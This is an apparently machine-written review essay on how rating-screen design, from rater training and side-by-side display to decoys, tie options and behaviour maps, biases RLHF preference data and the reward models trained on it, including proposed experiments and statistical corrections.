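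Showing numbers and training both had statistically significant effects on choices in the original game (p < 0.01). Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return (p = 0.016). Untrained raters already chose more in line with regret, which left less room to move them towards it. Raters trained to use partial return agreed with that rule less (4.2 out of 7) than raters trained to use regret agreed with theirs (6.3).

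Regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and raters had to learn it along with two games. Raters trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a 7-point scale of difficulty) and were less confident that they could calculate the measure they were taught.

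Where a vehicle comes out of a tunnel depends partly on luck. Entering one is the right decision when the vehicle is far from the goal, even if it happens to come out farther away. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, while the change in expected return also depends on where the vehicle ended up. To favour the change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Contrary to their prediction, this wording moved choices significantly towards regret and barely towards the change in expected return (p = 0.88). The question about better decision-making, meant to favour regret, had no significant effect.

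### How strong the effect on the reward is

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the learned rewards by looking at curves, without a statistical test. They randomly split each group's answers into training sets ten times and counted how many sets led to near-optimal driving. The ten splits reuse the same answers, so they can't show whether nine other raters would have produced a similar curve. In the spaceship game, regret training improved the learned reward without any detectable change in raters' choices, so that improvement may be chance.

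Training in partial return changed raters' choices as intended but made the learned reward worse, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards. The likely cause is how the routes were selected. If the reward model adds 2 points to every move, two three-move routes each gain 6 points, so the model fits the raters' choices as well as before. But each move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the trained vehicle will drive around forever instead of finishing. Only comparisons between routes of different lengths can reveal this mistake, and just 72 of the 500 pairs had one route that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the goal early, every group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often.

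The same issue affects the experiment that showed numbers on the screen. The researchers collected those comparisons in two batches, and every pair in the second batch included a route that ended early. This batch supplied 46% of the pairs for the group that saw partial return but 21% for the control group, so the partial return group's answers would have been better training data even if nobody had looked at the numbers. Regret does not have this problem with added constants, so the improvement from showing regret is more convincing.

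The researchers also removed people who misunderstood the game. In the wording experiment they removed 33 of 60. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 from both the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Less attentive raters could be affected quite differently.

### Options seen alone and side by side

People can reverse their preferences when they see options together instead of one at a time, even if the question stays the same. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed 116 students either one of two second-hand music dictionaries or both, and asked how much they would pay.

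| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Average price, seen alone | Average price, seen together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mainly by its cover. Those who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries, so they give the number of entries more weight.

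Hsee tested the idea with 112 students who set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students said they had a much better idea of how good the grades were than of how much experience the programs represented. Those who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Those who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively.

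A reward model fitted to these salaries would learn opposite rankings from the two groups. Suppose experience had no effect on the separate judgments. The 1.9-point difference in grades would then account for the whole $5,900 gap, or about $3,100 per point. If grades were worth the same in the joint judgments, the 60 extra programs must have been worth $7,900, enough to offset the $5,900 gap and add $2,000. A model trained on the separate judgments would give experience no weight, so the policy would earn no reward for improving it.

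A robot's speed could be similarly hard to judge. A rater watching a single clip may not know whether a hopping robot is fast for its kind, but will notice if it falls. Rating clips separately would then mostly reward staying upright, while comparing them would give more weight to speed. Even showing two long answers together may not be enough if raters can't find the matching parts, a problem DxHF's links address.

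Extra information can make a feature easier to evaluate when evaluators see only one option. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of two applicants with admission test scores of 610 and 590. Evaluators who see only one applicant and know that the average is 500 will probably consider either score good. If they know that the average is 600, they will tend to see 610 as good and 590 as bad. If they know the lowest and highest scores, the two applicants will seem further apart when the range is 550 to 650 than when it is 400 to 800. A note on a rating screen about typical or extreme behaviours could therefore change the score gaps that a reward model learns.

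People can also rate the better of two options lower when they judge each one separately. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the sets together. A rater who scores answers separately might similarly give a short, flawless answer a higher score than one with the same material, more useful points and a couple of minor errors, and a policy trained on such ratings would learn to leave out useful points.

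Side-by-side judgments aren't always better. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable. Comparisons can draw attention to differences that matter little in use. A chatbot's users normally see one answer at a time, so they may never notice a small difference in length or tone that decides a close comparison.

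Most rating work also falls between separate and joint evaluation, because someone who rates answers one after another can remember the earlier ones and compare. Hsee and colleagues call separate evaluation "pure" only when each person sees a single option, so their results probably overstate the difference between the two for raters who judge hundreds of answers.

### When a worse option changes the choice

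When an interface shows three or more options, even one that nobody would choose can affect which of the others people pick. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but slightly worse one appears with it. Psychologists call the worse option the decoy, the option it resembles the target, and the remaining option the competitor.

Most evidence for the effect comes from experiments that present the options as tables of numbers. Some researchers failed to reproduce it with pictures or physical objects, and others dispute those findings. In a gambling experiment, the effect disappeared when pie charts replaced the numerical probabilities.

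Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, tested this effect in scatterplots. They asked 305 people to choose a gym. One gym scored 2 for variety and 5 for cleanliness, and another scored 5 and 2. Some people also saw a decoy that matched the higher score of one of these gyms, the target, but fell below its lower score. The next table shows how much the decoy changed the target's share of choices, in percentage points.

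| Target | Numerical table | Scatterplot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaner gym | −6 | +18 |
| More varied gym | +20 | +3 |

Only the two large increases are statistically reliable, and Dimara and colleagues have no explanation for the uneven pattern. When they combined the two decoys, the data favoured an attraction effect over practically no effect by 34 to 1 for the table and 150 to 1 for the scatterplot. Only one person chose a decoy, so people evidently saw that the decoys were worse. A second experiment found that the bias persisted in scatterplots with about 20 dots. In the later *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, Dimara, Bailly and colleagues weakened the bias by highlighting the superior options but did not eliminate it.

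The usual formula for choosing from a list has no place for this effect. It implies that

P(target) / P(competitor) = exp(r(target) − r(competitor))

whatever else is on the list. If people choose the two equally often without a decoy, the fitted gap is zero. If a decoy moves 18 points to the target, the split becomes 68 to 32 and the fitted gap rises to 0.75, although neither option has changed.

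Decoys would mostly cancel out if they appeared equally often beside each option, but an interface that shows several answers from the same policy may not distribute them evenly. If the policy usually answers in one style and occasionally in another, an answer in the common style is more likely to appear beside a slightly worse version of itself. Raters could then favour that style partly because it is common, and training would make it more common still. A behaviour map could create a similar bias, because a good movement in a crowded cluster has many slightly worse neighbours. Nobody has tested either prediction with raters. Showing only two options avoids the problem unless raters remember a decoy from an earlier question.

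### From a single slider to a ranking with distances

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six sets of answer controls in a study they wrote in 2022:

- a slider for one option
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed
- sliders for several options at once
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
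- a ranking with ties and distances, in which people could leave gaps between options.

Every interface also had an "I don't know" control. The 360 participants worked on summaries of news articles or the colours of photos, with 30 people for each combination of task and interface. A program proposed settings, such as a summary's length or a photo's brightness, and people judged the results. After four rounds of preset proposals, the program used Bayesian optimization, which estimated how much the person would like each possible setting and how uncertain that estimate was, then chose new settings to try. People stopped when satisfied or after 20 rounds.

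The estimate, called the learned utility, has the same role as a reward model but covers one person's taste in one article or photo.

Showing more options made each round longer, but for summaries, people took about as long per option with the tied ranking as with pairs. They spent more time per option and went through more rounds with the single slider than with several sliders.

The controls had a clear effect on ties and "I don't know" answers. In the summary task, people who could mark ties but not distances recorded about half as many ties as people who could mark both, according to the fitted model. Marking distances may have made people think about how much better one option was, which could make near-ties easier to notice. The pair interface produced fewer ties than either ranking interface, but Ou and colleagues counted tied pairs, and a list of four contains six pairs that could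 tie, compared with one in the pair interface.

People who could not record ties when ranking summaries chose "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could. Many probably used it for options that seemed equally good. For photos, the difference was smaller and not statistically clear.

The results for learned utility are less convincing. Ou and colleagues report that the ranking with distances significantly outperformed every other interface on both tasks, but their detailed results support this only for photos. The table shows each interface's learned utility minus that of the ranking with distances, so a negative number means the ranking with distances scored higher.

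| Interface | Summaries | Photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | +0.229 (p < 0.001) | −0.170 (p < 0.001) |
| Ranking without ties | −0.007 (p = 0.780) | −0.061 (p = 0.032) |
| Ranking with ties | −0.024 (p = 0.390) | −0.062 (p = 0.028) |

For summaries, the pair interface has higher utility than the other two rankings, but the differences are far from significant. Ou and colleagues also claim that people using the ranking with distances gave summaries higher ratings than people using several sliders, but that difference isn't significant either (p = 0.169).

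The interfaces also used different optimization programs. The slider interfaces used one method, pairs used another, and the three rankings used an extended version of the pair method. All of them beat random search in tests on artificial problems, but that doesn't show they are equally good. The three rankings are the fairest comparison because they shared a program. That program apparently fitted only the order of the options, not the gaps between them, so any benefit from distances must have come from how people ranked the options.

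Learned utility is also the program's own estimate, so a higher number doesn't prove that people got better results. Ou and colleagues compared the ranking with distances against the five other interfaces on ten objective measures, such as a summary's overlap with a human-written one or a photo's change in brightness. Only 4 of the 50 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. These measures are poor guides to personal taste, especially for photos, but they provide little evidence that the interface changed the quality of the final output.

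### Ratings against rankings

Many projects score answers separately and convert the scores into comparisons, which assumes that the higher-scored answer would also win a direct comparison. In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with rankings about 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. People tended to rate denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers. This fits Hsee's explanation if density is easy to see in a single answer and errors are easier to spot beside a correct version.

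A language model trained on rankings did better than one trained on ratings when judges compared answers, but not when judges scored them. A team that uses the same format for training and testing may therefore miss a bias that comes from the format.

The 60% figure presumably includes ties, since random answers would disagree only 50% of the time if judges had two possible verdicts. A rater who gives two answers 5 out of 7 and then picks one in a direct comparison hasn't necessarily changed their mind, because the scale may be too coarse to show a small preference. People are also inconsistent within a single format, as Amershi's machine learning experts were when they labelled the same web pages twice. To measure the effect of the format, researchers would have to ask the same people to repeat each task and then check whether switching formats adds disagreement.

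Newer data doesn't settle whether people's ratings agree with their direct comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 led by similar margins in direct comparisons and in separate helpfulness ratings. But the totals can match even if the two methods disagree on many individual pairs, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Ou and colleagues assigned each person to one interface, so their study can't show whether the same person's ratings and rankings agree.

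Ratings also depend on how each rater uses the scale. Suppose answer A deserves one point more than answer B. A generous rater would give them 6 and 5, and a harsh rater 4 and 3. If the harsh rater scores only A and the generous rater only B, the program receives a 4 for A and a 5 for B, and ranks B higher. Comparing only scores from the same rater cancels out differences in generosity. Asking raters which answer is better does too, but it loses some information about the size of the gap. A ranking with distances is meant to keep that information, although two raters may also disagree about how large a difference in quality a given gap represents.

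### Ties and forced choices

When raters can't choose between two answers, the controls determine what the program learns from their indecision. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B. Forty prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 see no difference. The fitted gap depends on what happens to those 40. (These counts are invented.)

| What the 40 undecided raters do | Votes for A and B | Fitted gap, A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- |
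| Record a tie, which counts as half a vote each | 60 and 40 | 0.41 |
| Choose "can't tell", which the program drops | 40 and 20 | 0.69 |
| Guess at random because they must choose | 60 and 40 | 0.41 |
| Must choose, and 30 lean slightly towards A | 70 and 30 | 0.85 |
| Must choose, and all pick B because it is longer | 40 and 60 | −0.41 |

Forcing a choice can be better or worse than allowing ties, depending on how undecided raters choose. If they have a slight preference, a forced choice reveals it. If they guess at random, the average result is the same as with ties, but noisier. Forcing a choice does harm when they all use the same shortcut, because this biases the result. Placing the answers at random protects against a shortcut based on the side of the screen, but not against one based on length or formatting, which stay with the answer. If undecided raters all pick the longer answer,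 for example, the reward model learns to prefer length even though those raters had no opinion about which answer was better.

Dropping undecided raters causes a different problem. If nearly everyone thinks A and B are equal, the program loses its best evidence that their scores should be close, and may have no comparison between them.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate probability for a tie, which is why programs split the vote. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed an extension in 1970 that adds one:

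P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Here a = exp(r(A)), b = exp(r(B)), and ν measures how readily raters declare a tie. The probabilities of choosing A and B have the same denominator, with a and b as their numerators. For the 100 raters in the example, the best fit has a score gap of 0.69 and a ν of 1.41. Dropping the ties gives the same gap for this one pair. But with many pairs, the program also treats frequent ties as evidence that two scores are close, and ν can account for a general reluctance to choose.

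A program still needs a record of why a rater didn't choose. "These are equally good" is evidence about the reward, while "I can't tell" may mean that the view hid something or that the rater didn't understand the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers, which in the training experiment removed 27 of the control group's 500 answers, 9 from the group trained on regret and 3 from the group trained on partial return. Training therefore changed which comparisons reached the reward model, as well as which route raters chose. Removing the tie option had a similar effect in Ou and colleagues' summary task, where people often chose "I don't know" instead. The program discarded both kinds of answer, so even with the tie option it received no evidence that two summaries were equally good.

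## Testing for layout effects and correcting them

None of the studies described so far changes only the arrangement of the behaviours and then follows the raters' answers through to a trained policy. A single experiment could do both. With clips of a simulated walking robot, it might run like this:

1. Researchers collect 1,000 clips from policies of varying quality and keep 200 of them for testing.
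2. They draw two maps of the other 800. The dots, colours and controls are identical, but the distance formula gives more weight to speed on one map and to posture on the other. (Two cluster trees would work as well.)
3. They assign raters to the maps at random. Everyone gets the same instructions, question and time limit.
4. They randomly split the raters on each map into several teams and fit a reward model to each team's answers, using the same program and settings.
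5. They compare the labels, the reward models' scores for the 200 test clips, and policies trained on those scores.

Having several teams use each map shows how much reward models disagree for reasons other than layout. Even teams that see the same map contain different people who compare different clips, so their models will disagree somewhat. Suppose, using invented figures, that models from the same map disagree about which clip is better in 12% of test pairs, and models from different maps disagree in 15%. The layout then adds about 3 percentage points of disagreement. A study with one team per map would have measured only the 15%, and could not have separated the layout's effect from the noise. Researchers should compare how the models order the clips, not the raw scores, because each model's scores contain an arbitrary constant.

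Two teams per map give a baseline but are too few to rule out chance. Four reward models can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the split by map would show the largest difference one time in three even if layout had no effect. With four teams per map there are 35 possible splits, and that probability falls to 3%.

Policy training adds its own variation, which was large in Kompatscher and colleagues' simulation, so each reward model needs several training runs.

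Random assignment should also balance the raters' circumstances across layouts. If the morning shift used one layout and a tired evening shift used the other, fatigue could be mistaken for a layout effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats working conditions as a technical variable, although the size of their effect on models is unknown.

### Separating what raters compare from what they prefer

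A map can change the learned reward through the clips raters choose to compare or through the answers they give. To separate these effects, researchers would take a second step and show new raters the pairs from each map's training data, one pair at a time on a plain screen. They would then refit the reward models to the new answers.

If the models still differ by map, the choice of comparisons matters. If the difference disappears, the original answers probably depended on the map. If it only shrinks, that would suggest both effects contribute.

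Neither step shows which map produces the better reward. Judging this requires a standard independent of both maps, such as the true reward in a simulated task.

### How many judgments the experiment needs

Suppose every rater also judges the same test pair on their assigned layout. To detect a difference between the share p₁ who choose clip A on one layout and the share p₂ who choose it on the other, each layout needs about

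n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Share choosing A on the two layouts | Difference in fitted score gap | Judgments per layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 60% | 0.41 | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 0.20 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 0.08 | 9,800 |

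Most experiments would pool many test pairs and collect several judgments from each rater. Those judgments aren't independent, because one person may consistently favour speed or misread the same kind of clip. If each rater makes m judgments with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Detecting a difference between 55% and 50% then takes about 5,400 judgments per layout, from 108 raters. With ten judgments per rater, about 2,300 would be enough, but roughly 230 raters would have to learn the interface.

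If every rater used both maps, many personal differences would cancel out, but habits from the first map could carry over to the second.

These are counts of judgments, not labels, so a group comparison that produces 16 labels counts as one. The experiment also needs more variety than the ten pairs in the DxHF study.

The closest existing experiment concerns offensive language and hate speech. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, summarise a 2023 study by Christoph Kern and colleagues that compared five designs for collecting labels. The share of items labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across the designs, and the share labelled hate speech from 27% to 34%. Models trained on the labels ranged from 77% to 80% in balanced accuracy for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a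 model's accuracy on each category.)

The study examined how the design of a labelling task affected the models trained on its labels. But the models were classifiers, and Eckman and colleagues suspect that order effects caused some of the differences, so the result provides little evidence about grouping behaviours on a map.

### Changing what raters see

Before such an experiment is done, one way project teams can help protect their data is to give different layouts to different raters, so that one layout's quirks don't affect every judgment. This works well for bias toward one side of the screen, because swapping two answers reverses the bias. A map has no such opposite, so if one map widens the gap between two robots by 0.5 and another narrows it by 0.1, an even mix still leaves a bias of about 0.2. Mixing layouts also makes the answers noisier, and it doesn't correct a flaw that raters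 miss in every layout.

Showing each rater several projections at once lets them check whether a cluster on one map stays together on another. t-SNE and UMAP can share the same distortions, so pairing either with PCA gives a better check than pairing them with each other. The extra map takes time to read, though, and no map can show a difference that its underlying features don't capture.

Raters can also regroup the clips themselves, as in Kompatscher and colleagues' comparison view, but this takes time and corrects only the grouping errors they notice.

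A program can look for exceptions in a cluster by having the user compare random pairs of states from it. In a cluster of 90 good states and 10 bad ones, 18% of random pairs contain one of each, so ten pairs have an 87% chance of including at least one mixed pair. The answers also supply comparisons that group judgments leave out. However, most of the pairs will contain two similar states, and the reward model learns little from them when the cluster is uniform.

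### Recording the layout and modelling its effect

To correct for layout later, a project needs to save more than which item won. It also needs to record which layout the rater saw, where each item stood and which items the rater opened. Eckman and colleagues recommend collecting paradata (data about the labelling process), such as the time spent on each item, revisions and confidence. With records of what raters examined, a program could use inverse propensity weighting to give more weight to choices from parts of a map that raters rarely examined.

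A program could also include the layout in the preference model. For layout L,

log odds of choosing x over y = r(x) − r(y) + h(L, x) − h(L, y)

where h(L, x) is the amount that layout L adds to the apparent quality of x. Suppose raters on one map produce a score gap of 1.4 between two robots, and raters on another produce a gap of 0.6. The difference of 0.8 is the effect of changing maps, if the assignment was random and the samples were large.

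But the answers don't determine how much of each gap is real. The true gap could be 1.0, with one map adding 0.4 and the other subtracting 0.4. It could also be 1.4, with the first map accurate and the second subtracting 0.8. In general, a program can add any amount to r(x) and subtract the same amount from h(L, x) on every layout without changing its predictions.

Separating the reward from the layout effects requires an extra assumption. The simplest is that the layout effects average to zero, which defines the reward as the average across the layouts in the study. Adding a third layout could then change the corrected reward even if no rater changed their mind.

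### Asking the same question again

Repeating questions can show how much layout affects an individual rater's answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In its example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a cost of $5,000.

To adapt this to layout, a project could show half of the repeats on the original layout and half on another. In another invented example, raters give the same answer 85% of the time on the original layout but only 78% on the other, so the change of layout accounts for about 7 points of inconsistency. Without the repeats on the original layout, the project would count raters' ordinary slips as layout effects.

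Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. If a rater's true consistency is 80%, an estimate from 20 items has a margin of error of about 18 points. Pooling the repeats across many raters can still reveal a problem with the layout.

Their more thorough options add new wordings for some items, or bring raters back after a week or two and interview some of them. They estimate that the most thorough option adds 50% or more to the cost. Even then, consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable, even if the designers meant something else.

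### Finding what a dataset rewards

All these checks require someone to suspect a layout effect first. Feature-discovery methods start from the finished data and look for patterns that nobody has named in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate two things:

- Measurable preferences concern features that differ between the answers raters compared. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the data can't show whether raters like formality.
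- Expressed preferences concern features that predict which answer raters chose.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each pair with a few active features, here about four out of 32. For each feature, a language model then describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs where the feature is strong. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match it. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

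Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. Four of them appear in the table: votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and two collections of conversations about values, PRISM and Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
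| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The last row shows why the features need checking against the examples. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters identified as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, but a reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

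Researchers can also use the features to correct the data. On LMArena, many votes favoured an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills.

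On average, the 32 features provided 67% of the improvement over chance achieved by a reward model trained directly on the text. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The associations are correlations, so they leave the causes ambiguous, as the arena votes on style do.

A layout experiment would remove part of that ambiguity. With layouts randomly assigned, researchers could run the method separately on the answers from each layout and attribute a difference in a feature's effect to the layout. They would also need to check the measurable preferences, because a map that changes which pairs raters compare can also change which features the data can measure.

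*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into written principles, which may help to identify raters' biases. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores datasets for how strongly they encourage particular traits. Bold and italic text scores 0.17 in MultiPref, 0.08 in arena data and 0.01 in PRISM. These scores may differ because the interfaces displayed that text differently, but there are other possible reasons.

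These methods describe the labels, but a reward model may learn something different from them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model whose internal features people can inspect. For example, one feature responds to structured, analytical content and another to ethical considerations. Comparing such features between reward models trained on labels from two layouts would show whether a difference in the labels carried over to the models.

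### Whether there is a preference to recover

Correcting for layout seems to assume that raters have a preference that the layout distorts. This is plausible when one robot walks and the other falls over, or when one answer contains an obvious error. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this holds for many RLHF tasks with clear differences in quality. In such cases, a better view, more raters and a correction for position should bring the learned reward closer to what people want.

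They doubt that it holds for harder questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They draw on decades of survey research and psychology to argue that people often have no settled opinion before someone asks. A rater builds one from whatever stands out at that moment, so the preference is "partially formed by the asking". If so, no layout is neutral, because a different layout would have produced a different but equally genuine judgment.

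Ghafouri and colleagues drew some of their evidence from the PRISM dataset, in which one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference. They selected only inconsistent cases, so the count of 25 doesn't show how common such ratings are. PRISM raters also scored competing answers from several models, so the same reply may have looked poor beside one set of answers and good beside another.

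In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of those prompts.

The details support a smaller number than the headline figure. The analysis simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing five raters from the whole group, the more consistent half or the less consistent half. Compared with votes from the whole group, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed with the more consistent half and 11 changed with the less consistent half. The headline figure appears to combine these counts, which total 28 (18.7%).

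The choice of prompts also makes flips more likely. Li and colleagues favored borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of 11 harm levels, where a small shift in ratings can change the majority. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them may count as inconsistent. The more consistent half gave ratings that were 13 points higher on average, which could partly reflect a stricter standard. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

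An analysis of wording in PluriHarms is closer to a layout test. The researchers compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. For one pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3) because the individual differences largely canceled out. For a pair about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, the average was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other, a shift that adding raters wouldn't remove.

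Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The survey tested changes in wording, not layout, and is too small to estimate how common such effects are.

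Even if preferences are partly constructed, some layouts are worse than others. Raters who have never thought about robot hands would still want to know whether the hand grasped the object or only hovered in front of it. The argument that no layout is neutral is strongest when raters can see all the relevant facts and have to decide how much each matters.

Averaging across contexts is a possible compromise. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on a weak preference for A. Varying the layout would give an estimate of this average. They add that averaging doesn't make sense for answers that don't reflect a preference, or for variation caused by surface features such as wording and order, which a model shouldn't learn.

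### Steering raters on purpose

If every interface influences raters, designers could choose the influence that makes raters' answers easiest to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this by training raters to follow the preference model that the algorithm assumes. Their game set the goal in advance, so they could teach raters how to judge without changing the goal. This is harder when raters judge whether a response is respectful, for example, because teaching them how to judge also teaches them what to value.

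Serena Booth, one of the researchers on that study, has criticised this kind of influence in commercial RLHF. In CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), she writes that companies commonly screen people for agreeable preferences and then tell them what those preferences should mean. The assumptions used to fit the reward can distort the answers further. The study and her criticism are compatible if designers steer raters only towards a clearer way of answering and leave the values to them, but an interface can easily influence both.

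What counts as a correction depends on why a project asks people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Coyne's paper discusses instructions, validation and aggregation, but the roles have consequences for layout too:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. A good layout brings raters' answers closer to the ones the designers would give.
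- Evidence: raters help to establish a fact or to find out what a community believes. For a fact, a good layout makes raters more accurate. For a community's beliefs, it should preserve real disagreement, so higher agreement isn't necessarily an improvement.
- Authority: a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system behaves. Designers who choose a layout because it produces the verdict they want would undermine that right.

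Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and treating each according to its purpose. For example, a project might give trained raters highlighted claims and a search engine to check accuracy, then use several layouts to ask a representative sample of people about offensiveness.

### Disclosing the screen

Outsiders can't assess any of these choices if companies don't describe them. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. They focus on how companies select and instruct raters, and find that current practice falls short of survey standards, including those for defining the population and for checking that a question measures what it should. After reading OpenAI's public documents from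 2017 onwards, they conclude that current disclosure is too limited to meaningfully evaluate whose values a deployed system reflects.

Survey researchers treat the design of a questionnaire as part of the measurement, and the same reasoning applies to the screen raters use. Eckman and colleagues ask machine learning researchers to release their labelling instructions and screenshots of the interface. That may be enough when the screen shows only a pair of answers, but to redraw a behaviour map as the raters saw it, outsiders would also need the features, the distance formula, the projection settings and the random seed.
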